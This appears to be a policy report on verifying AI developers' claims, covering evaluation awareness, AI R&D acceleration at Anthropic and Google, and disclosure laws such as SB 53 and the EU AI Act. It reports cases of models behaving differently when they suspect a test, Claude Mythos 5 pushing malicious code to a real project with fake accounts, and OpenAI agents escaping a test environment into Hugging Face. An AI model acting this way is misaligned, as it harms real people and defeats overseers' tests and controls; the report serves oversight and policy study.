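Anthropic's own figures point to the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the company's system card for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 96%, which comes from a different test and counts every case where the model considered that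 it might be in a test. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the change is for better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

When a model detects that it is being tested, this distorts tests of behavior more than tests of capability. A model that breaks into a simulated network by the intended route has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. Good behavior, however, may only show that the model can identify how testers want it to behave.

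Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, or they can work on the model's internals. In one method, called steering, they adjust the model's internal activity, for example to suppress the idea that it is in a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. This takes much deeper access than sending prompts and reading answers, and UK AISI could not even see all the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers and would benefit from deeper access, argues that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control.

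### The incident of July 2026

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It deliberately left their internet access on, as it normally did, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI says no harm resulted. The total in Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) includes actions by OpenAI's agents as well as Anthropic's.

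The exercise was meant to measure skill, so its score could not explain this behavior. UK AISI published an incident report in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and starting to monitor tests as they ran. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) then examined why the model had acted as it did, and Anthropic did a separate analysis.

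In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believed nothing was real. This is sound advice, because the people the model attacked in July were real.

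Newer Claude models behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized they were being tested. The public can expect the same improvement in ordinary use if training explains it, but a government that relied on the new results would be falsely reassured if the models were only reacting to the test.

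## Evidence about AI use inside the companies

Claims about internal use are the hardest of the four kinds to check, because outsiders rarely see what a developer's staff do with its models. A government tester may get a model before its release, but the staff have often been using it already. When Anthropic's engineers work with an unreleased model, there are no customers to survey, payments to trace or public products to test.

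Leaving out internal models can change the answer to questions such as whether AI progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models can argue that the pace has stayed the same apart from one jump when Mythos arrived, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Including the most recent ones raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

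Public records of AI research show no such change. In August, METR (2026) examined how quickly people were improving the training of two small, widely studied systems, the language model nanoGPT and image classifiers for the CIFAR-10 dataset. AI had contributed to some of the records, but progress had not clearly sped up, while the discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics had sped up. METR found this contrast puzzling. These records are weak evidence about what happens inside the companies, because the companies' largest experiments are private.

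### What the companies said in 2026

Most company statements are about code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 50% in autumn 2025 and that human developers review the code. Google also said that a complex code migration took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier. Migrations are often repetitive and easy to check, so they are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

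Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, explains why Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code since 2024 need not mean an equal rise in research. Suppose a team of fixed size spends half its time on coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs both in the same proportion. If AI made coding instant, the team could spend all its time on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Its code output would also double but could not rise further.

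On these assumptions, an eightfold rise in code would mean at least four times as much code per project. Some of the extra code may be valuable, for example if it tests results more thoroughly or replaces work people used to do by hand. But the rise in code alone can't show how much faster the research is going. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

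In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the steady upward trend in Google's internal capability index. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

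In an interview published by the Financial Times on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The process involves AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu credited the process with better models and faster launches but did not claim that it runs without people.

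The 88% figure is compatible with Google's claim that AI writes 75% of new code. Suppose that all changes are the same size and that AI alone wrote the 12% that needed no human steering or contribution. AI would then have to write about 72% of the code in the other 88% to reach 75% overall. A programmer who tells an agent what to build and corrects its second attempt has steered the change, even if she typed none of it. (The two figures may also cover different groups of staff.)

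AI could be a major factor in progress that has not sped up if, for example, research is getting more difficult. Suppose that a lab's researchers used to raise its capability index by ten points a year, and would now manage only six without AI. If AI adds four points, the index still rises by ten. A trend line can't test this explanation, because it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Google could test it by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing budget, and comparing their results.

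The two accounts may also refer to different results. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, each with a different balance of speed and depth. If AI helped engineers tune and debug these versions, it could have shortened the launch schedule without speeding up improvement in Google's best model. To check this, an outsider would need to know when each model, including those Google never released, finished training and how it scored on the index.

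The report's phrase "end-to-end" also matters because halving the time for a step that takes up a fifth of a project makes the whole project only 10% shorter. Records of how long each stage takes would show whether the time saved on coding carried through to finished research or whether projects then waited longer for chips or human decisions. Timing is a less convincing explanation. AI could have become more useful in the roughly six weeks between Argon's release and the interview, but Google must have been developing some of the later models well before then.

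The audiences also differed. A safety report that finds little acceleration reassures regulators, while an interview about AI helping to build better AI appeals to investors. The October report deserves more weight because its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. Most likely, AI was doing a good deal of the work by the autumn, but Google's overall progress had not clearly sped up. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) says that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. If Google published that share every quarter, outsiders would learn more than they can from the phrase "a major factor".

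### How fast developers felt and how fast they were

Even honest staff may not know how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. According to Willison, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

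That result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects well, so it should not be used to estimate what AI does today. It still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time, which is a problem for any company that relies on staff surveys.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers. In February, METR (2026) published estimates of how AI changed the time tasks took, for developers returning from the first trial and for new recruits. A negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

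| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but the interval for each includes zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against posts that present the 18% speed-up as proven, because METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

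The trial's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, so the trial probably lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks AI probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger among those who declined to take part. Agents also make working time harder to measure, because a developer can do something else while one runs.

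A developer would have the same difficulty running this experiment on its own staff, who rely on AI at least as much. Randomly assigning them an older or a newer model would be easier than taking AI away. It would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but this is most of what a government needs to know to detect acceleration.

An AI developer has already used a staff survey in a safety case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its model. In a review dated May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is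 to get accurate answers to such questions.

### What outsiders saw at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed outside evidence on internal use comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also reviewed employee surveys and data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

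METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

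METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI's extra help explains about 40% of current progress, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. AI can therefore greatly speed up a company's research while people still do some of the essential work, which makes Google's two accounts easier to reconcile.

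Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

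Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had access to the redacted material, but much of it had several plausible readings, and they were uncertain how to combine them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

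The arrangement at OpenAI was shorter and narrower. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found gaps in it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Measures a government could request

A government can ask how much of a company's work AI does without knowing how the company trains its models. Four measures would provide most of the information missing from the public statements.

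| Measure | What to ask for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research computing directed by AI | Chip-hours for experiments that an AI agent chose and started, as a share of all research chip-hours | A person may approve a plan from which an agent starts 1,000 experiments, and companies could count these either way |
| Task completion without human correction | Share of a random sample of assigned tasks that AI finished with no human edits or further instructions | The share falls if staff start to give AI harder tasks, even if the AI has improved |
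| Time from idea to result | Median days from a written proposal to a conclusive result, for experiments of similar size | Waiting for chips can hide faster work by people and AI |
| Gap between internal and public models | Scores of the best model in each group, on the same tests and date | Tests that are too easy make the gap look small |

The four measures are more useful together. If agents direct a growing share of computing but results take as long as before, AI may be running many experiments of little value. If results come faster but people still correct most of AI's work, the company is benefiting from AI but is not close to full automation. Google's 88% is similar to the second measure, but it counts code changes, and research also involves choosing what to try and deciding what the results mean.

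The fourth measure would help governments judge how out of date the public evidence is. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's earlier pace of about 14 points a year, an internal model that scores seven points above the best public one is six months ahead. If progress is now twice as fast, the same gap is a lead of three months. A government should therefore ask for the scores as well as any lead in months that the company calculates from them.

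The first measure is probably the hardest to get. Chip schedulers normally log which account started each job, so a company should be able to produce a figure. But someone would first have to decide which jobs count as research and whether a person or an agent chose them. Anthropic's decision to drop the compute check suggests that a voluntary request for such records may fail.

### A proposal to require disclosure

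*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 26, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models by requiring companies to disclose how they use it. The group published the framework while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

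Some existing laws touch on internal use, but outsiders learned about the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave METR access. The proposed requirement would also cover companies that have not given outsiders access. If Google had to report the same measures every quarter, an official could compare them with the October report and the November interview.

Companies could reasonably object that disclosure would help their rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions at METR, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A rival that learned which step was holding Anthropic back, or which one AI had sped up most, could redirect its own research. This argues strongly against publishing everything, but only weakly against giving the figures to a government in confidence. The government could then publish ranges or industry totals, though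 with so few frontier developers, even a total might reveal a good deal about each.

Gaming the figures would be harder to prevent. Suppose a law imposed extra duties once AI directed more than half of a company's research computing. The company could have an employee click to approve each batch of experiments and report that people directed all of them. Companies could also split tasks into smaller ones to raise the completion rate, or delay naming an internal model so that it did not count. A company that wanted to impress investors would have reason to push the same figures up. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and a disclosure law would have to define it before the first reporting deadline.

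Fixed definitions would help, as would a right to inspect a random sample of the underlying logs. It would also be wise not to attach a legal threshold to any single measure, at least until officials have seen a year or two of data. Officials would also need to be able to question the staff who produced the figures. METR had eleven weeks, 15 interviews and a cooperative company, and still thought the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 or to 3 times the old rate. An official with only a four-number form would face a much wider range of uncertainty.

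## Disclosure required by law

METR learned what it did about Anthropic because the company gave it access, and Anthropic was free to drop a planned check halfway through. Compelled disclosure removes that freedom, and governments compel it in three ways. A standing duty makes companies report at fixed times or after certain events, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A request power lets a regulator choose what to ask a particular company. An investigation lets an agency issue subpoenas, which are enforceable demands for documents or testimony, usually because it suspects someone has broken the law.

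A standing duty to disclose applies to every company the law covers, but only to information that legislators thought to require in advance. Governments can also subpoena internal emails, but they do this after the event and to few companies. American AI laws rely mostly on standing duties, while the European Union has added strong powers to request information.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

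Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

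The frameworks and model reports are public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must report anonymised incident totals to the legislature and governor each year.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their own framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the state attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith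 exemption.

The ban helps because a system card can serve as the required model report. Companies used to publish system cards voluntarily, and now a false statement about catastrophic risk in one can lead to a lawsuit. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that lied about how many people use its chatbot, or how much of its code AI writes, would not normally break SB 53. Google's October finding of no significant acceleration was in a safety report, so the ban may well apply to it, but it probably does not apply to the November interview about what drives the lab's progress.

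### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also has two tiers of developers, with the heavier duties starting at $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a framework. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A false statement or missing report can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

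The bigger difference is that New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can write rules as well as enforce the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers must file disclosure statements, renew them every two years and pay fees to fund the department's AI office. The department may also consider additional reporting requirements that help "facilitate safety and transparency". It could therefore try to require figures such as the share of research computing directed by AI without a new statute, though a company might challenge its authority to do so in court.

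Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, so any gap in the definition affects all three laws.

### The EU's power to ask and to test

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

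These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay the separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer must then provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access, can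 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office's testing power is on paper the strongest of the three, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to hand over a model. If a developer told the Commission that its model could not help with a cyberattack, the AI Office could ask for the test results and, if they were inadequate, run its own test. Unreleased models are harder to examine, because the Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore not be covered, and the previous section's hardest questions are about such models.

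| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Two similar tiers | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives it | Public; Cal OES for incidents and internal use | Public; Department of Financial Services | AI Office; businesses that build on the model; public for the training-data summary |
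| Who can check | Attorney general, by suing | Department of Financial Services | Commission, by demanding documents or testing the model |
| Maximum penalty for a false answer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The reporting order that the United States repealed

For about a year, the US federal government also imposed a standing reporting duty on some AI companies. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to apply this duty to companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Wilful refusal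 was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. Epoch AI puts Stargate's Abilene site at 20 times that speed, so the order would have given Commerce a figure that outsiders now estimate from photographs of chillers.

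The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The government never published the reports, so it is hard to judge whether officials learned anything from them that was not in the companies' public documents. Congress has not replaced the order, though several bills are pending.

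### What the first filings have shown

SB 53's first real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The public learned about the incident from the two companies. At a hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

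Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents arguably met the second condition, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet.

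Their main objection is that an official often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to provide the facts for that investigation. They would instead require companies to report whatever is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. The form also has only four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A company could complete it truthfully without mentioning how long it took to notice the problem or whether it had seen warning signs.

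Voluntary disclosure was incomplete. After OpenAI came forward, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, but Mission Local notes that OpenAI was connected to an earlier incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website, only after Reuters reported on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

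Even some legislators do not know what companies have filed confidentially. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing. The first yearly summary should at least show whether Cal OES has reviewed any incident reports. The law does not require a similar summary of the internal-use filings. Those filings need only summarize "any assessment", and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, so a company that does less assessment has less to report.

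The public frameworks have been more useful because outsiders can compare them with what companies do. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, that the model had reached that level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI disputes this reading of its framework. The group relied on two public documents and a law that made one of them binding, so it needed no inside access. But a company can lower its risk of such allegations by writing a vaguer framework.

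Outsiders can read even less in Europe. Most leading developers signed the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, which commits them to send the AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office does not routinely publish these reports. In the first year of filings, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for a false report.

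### User numbers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, written mainly for social media and online shops, has produced one of the few adoption figures that an AI company must publish. It requires online platforms and search engines, apart from small firms, to publish their average monthly active users in the EU every six months. Regulators can ask how a company calculated its figure, and a misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million such users as "very large", which brings stricter duties and supervision by the Commission.

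ChatGPT's search feature is covered because it works as a search engine. OpenAI has published these averages for the EU:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 31, 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million |

Some of the growth came from OpenAI's product decisions. The company opened search to all free accounts in December 2024 and to people without accounts in February 2025. ChatGPT can also search the web automatically, so a change in how readily it does so can add "search users" who never asked for a search. The count excludes people who used ChatGPT without triggering a search and everyone outside the EU.

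Official surveys offer a rough check. Eurostat found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used a generative AI tool in 2025, which is about 110 million people. That is fewer than OpenAI reported for one feature of one product. The survey covered three months, so its number should have been larger than a monthly one. Timing may explain part of the gap, since use was growing quickly and much of the survey took place before the summer. OpenAI may also have counted some people more than once, particularly those who used several devices without logging in. A regulator could settle this by asking OpenAI how it removes duplicates.

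A company near the designation threshold has a reason to report a low user count, because designation is costly. Most announced user numbers tend to be too high instead. A government that has both figures can therefore treat the legal filing as roughly a lower bound and the marketing figure as roughly an upper bound, provided they cover the same product and period.

### The empty checkbox

New York requires companies to answer a question about automation when they file layoff notices, the clearest example of mandatory disclosure about adoption. An employer that ticks the automation box must also name the technology responsible, according to the National Law Review. By spring 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

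Employers have reasons not to admit that they replaced workers with AI. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions damage to a company's reputation. It also says firms can take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology, which makes any one layoff hard to trace to it. The governor had the question about AI added to a form, and the layoff law itself sets no penalty for a wrong answer.

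An honest answer may not reveal much either. Suppose an insurer's claims software lets each clerk handle a third more cases. The insurer stops replacing clerks who leave, and a year later it merges two half-empty offices and lays off 250 people. Its managers can truthfully say the layoffs were due to the merger. If the insurer had kept shrinking only by not replacing clerks who left, it would never have filed a notice.

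Smaller layoffs can also go unreported. According to SHRM, an association for human resources managers, New York employers with 50 or more full-time staff must file a notice if they lay off 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one location. An employer could therefore lay off 200 people from an office of 900 because of AI without filing a notice.

A ticked box would also not show how many jobs AI had replaced, because an employer would tick it whether AI explained ten of 300 layoffs or all of them. A bill in the New York State Senate would write the disclosure into the layoff law, which could give it more force. It would help more to ask employers how many of the jobs consisted mainly of tasks that software now does. Still, the notices are public and name the employer, so anyone can compare an unticked box with what the company told its investors about AI and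 savings.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Investigators can ask for the documents behind a statement. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed both companies in October. According to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials. The agency also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

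The marketing materials matter because US law bans deceptive business practices, whether or not AI is involved. If a company told customers that it monitored its agents closely, agency staff can compare that claim with the incident logs. Lying to the staff is a federal crime. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand, but if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court. The agency keeps the documents confidential, so legislators and the public may learn nothing unless the case ends in a complaint or a settlement. A first offence often leads to an order to stop rather than a fine.

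California's attorney general moved faster, with a lawsuit that Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) on November 17, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. These allegations are unproven, but the lawsuit gives the state a way to demand the internal records that would prove or disprove them. The complaint's cover cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to the Florida Attorney General, Florida had already sued OpenAI in June,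 alleging that it hid risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

Securities law covers a wider range of claims, because investors care about capability, adoption and savings as well as safety. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI, for a combined $400,000. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to help with most orders. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were doing it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

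Those cases involved small companies and plainly false claims. A claim like "AI writes 90% of our code" would be much harder to prosecute, since the company could defend it by choosing a convenient definition afterwards. Still, the cases show what an investigator with access to records can establish. Whether Presto's claim was true depended on the share of orders that needed human help, and governments would need the same kind of measure for AI research. Anthropic now faces legal risk too, because a listed company can be liable to investors for a materially false statement in its prospectus even if nobody meant to deceive them.

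### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees can tell investigators where to look. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about each report.

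SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports on critics who think the amendments left too little protection. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, since SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal has less protection than a colleague on the team.

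New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

For claims about adoption or internal use, US securities law probably offers employees more. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An analyst who knows her company inflated its user numbers in a filing could report it and be paid. If the company inflated them only in a blog post that no investor relied on, there might be no securities violation for her to report.

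### Why a required answer can still be wrong

When a law requires companies to disclose information, someone still has to check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. But the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Cal OES must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, question its staff or test a model. An earlier version, as described by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

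The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or assessors they choose. This is close to true for unreleased models and internal use, but government testers also evaluate models, and outsiders test released ones.

How well penalties keep companies honest depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's 3% fine would be much larger, at up to $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and more than $1 billion on this year's. But even a large fine deters little if a false answer would probably go unnoticed. SB 53 also exempts good-faith mistakes, which may be more common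 than lies on questions such as how much AI speeds up research.

Inspection can catch mistakes as well as lies, and it is where the Commission's power to test models could matter most. California may follow. In November a state report recommended mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass most of these recommendations. SB 53 already has one provision that would help an inspector. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. A court or a future regulator could order the company to produce that version.

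Companies will resist some of this. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Confidential inspection would address much of this objection if companies trust the agency to keep their secrets.

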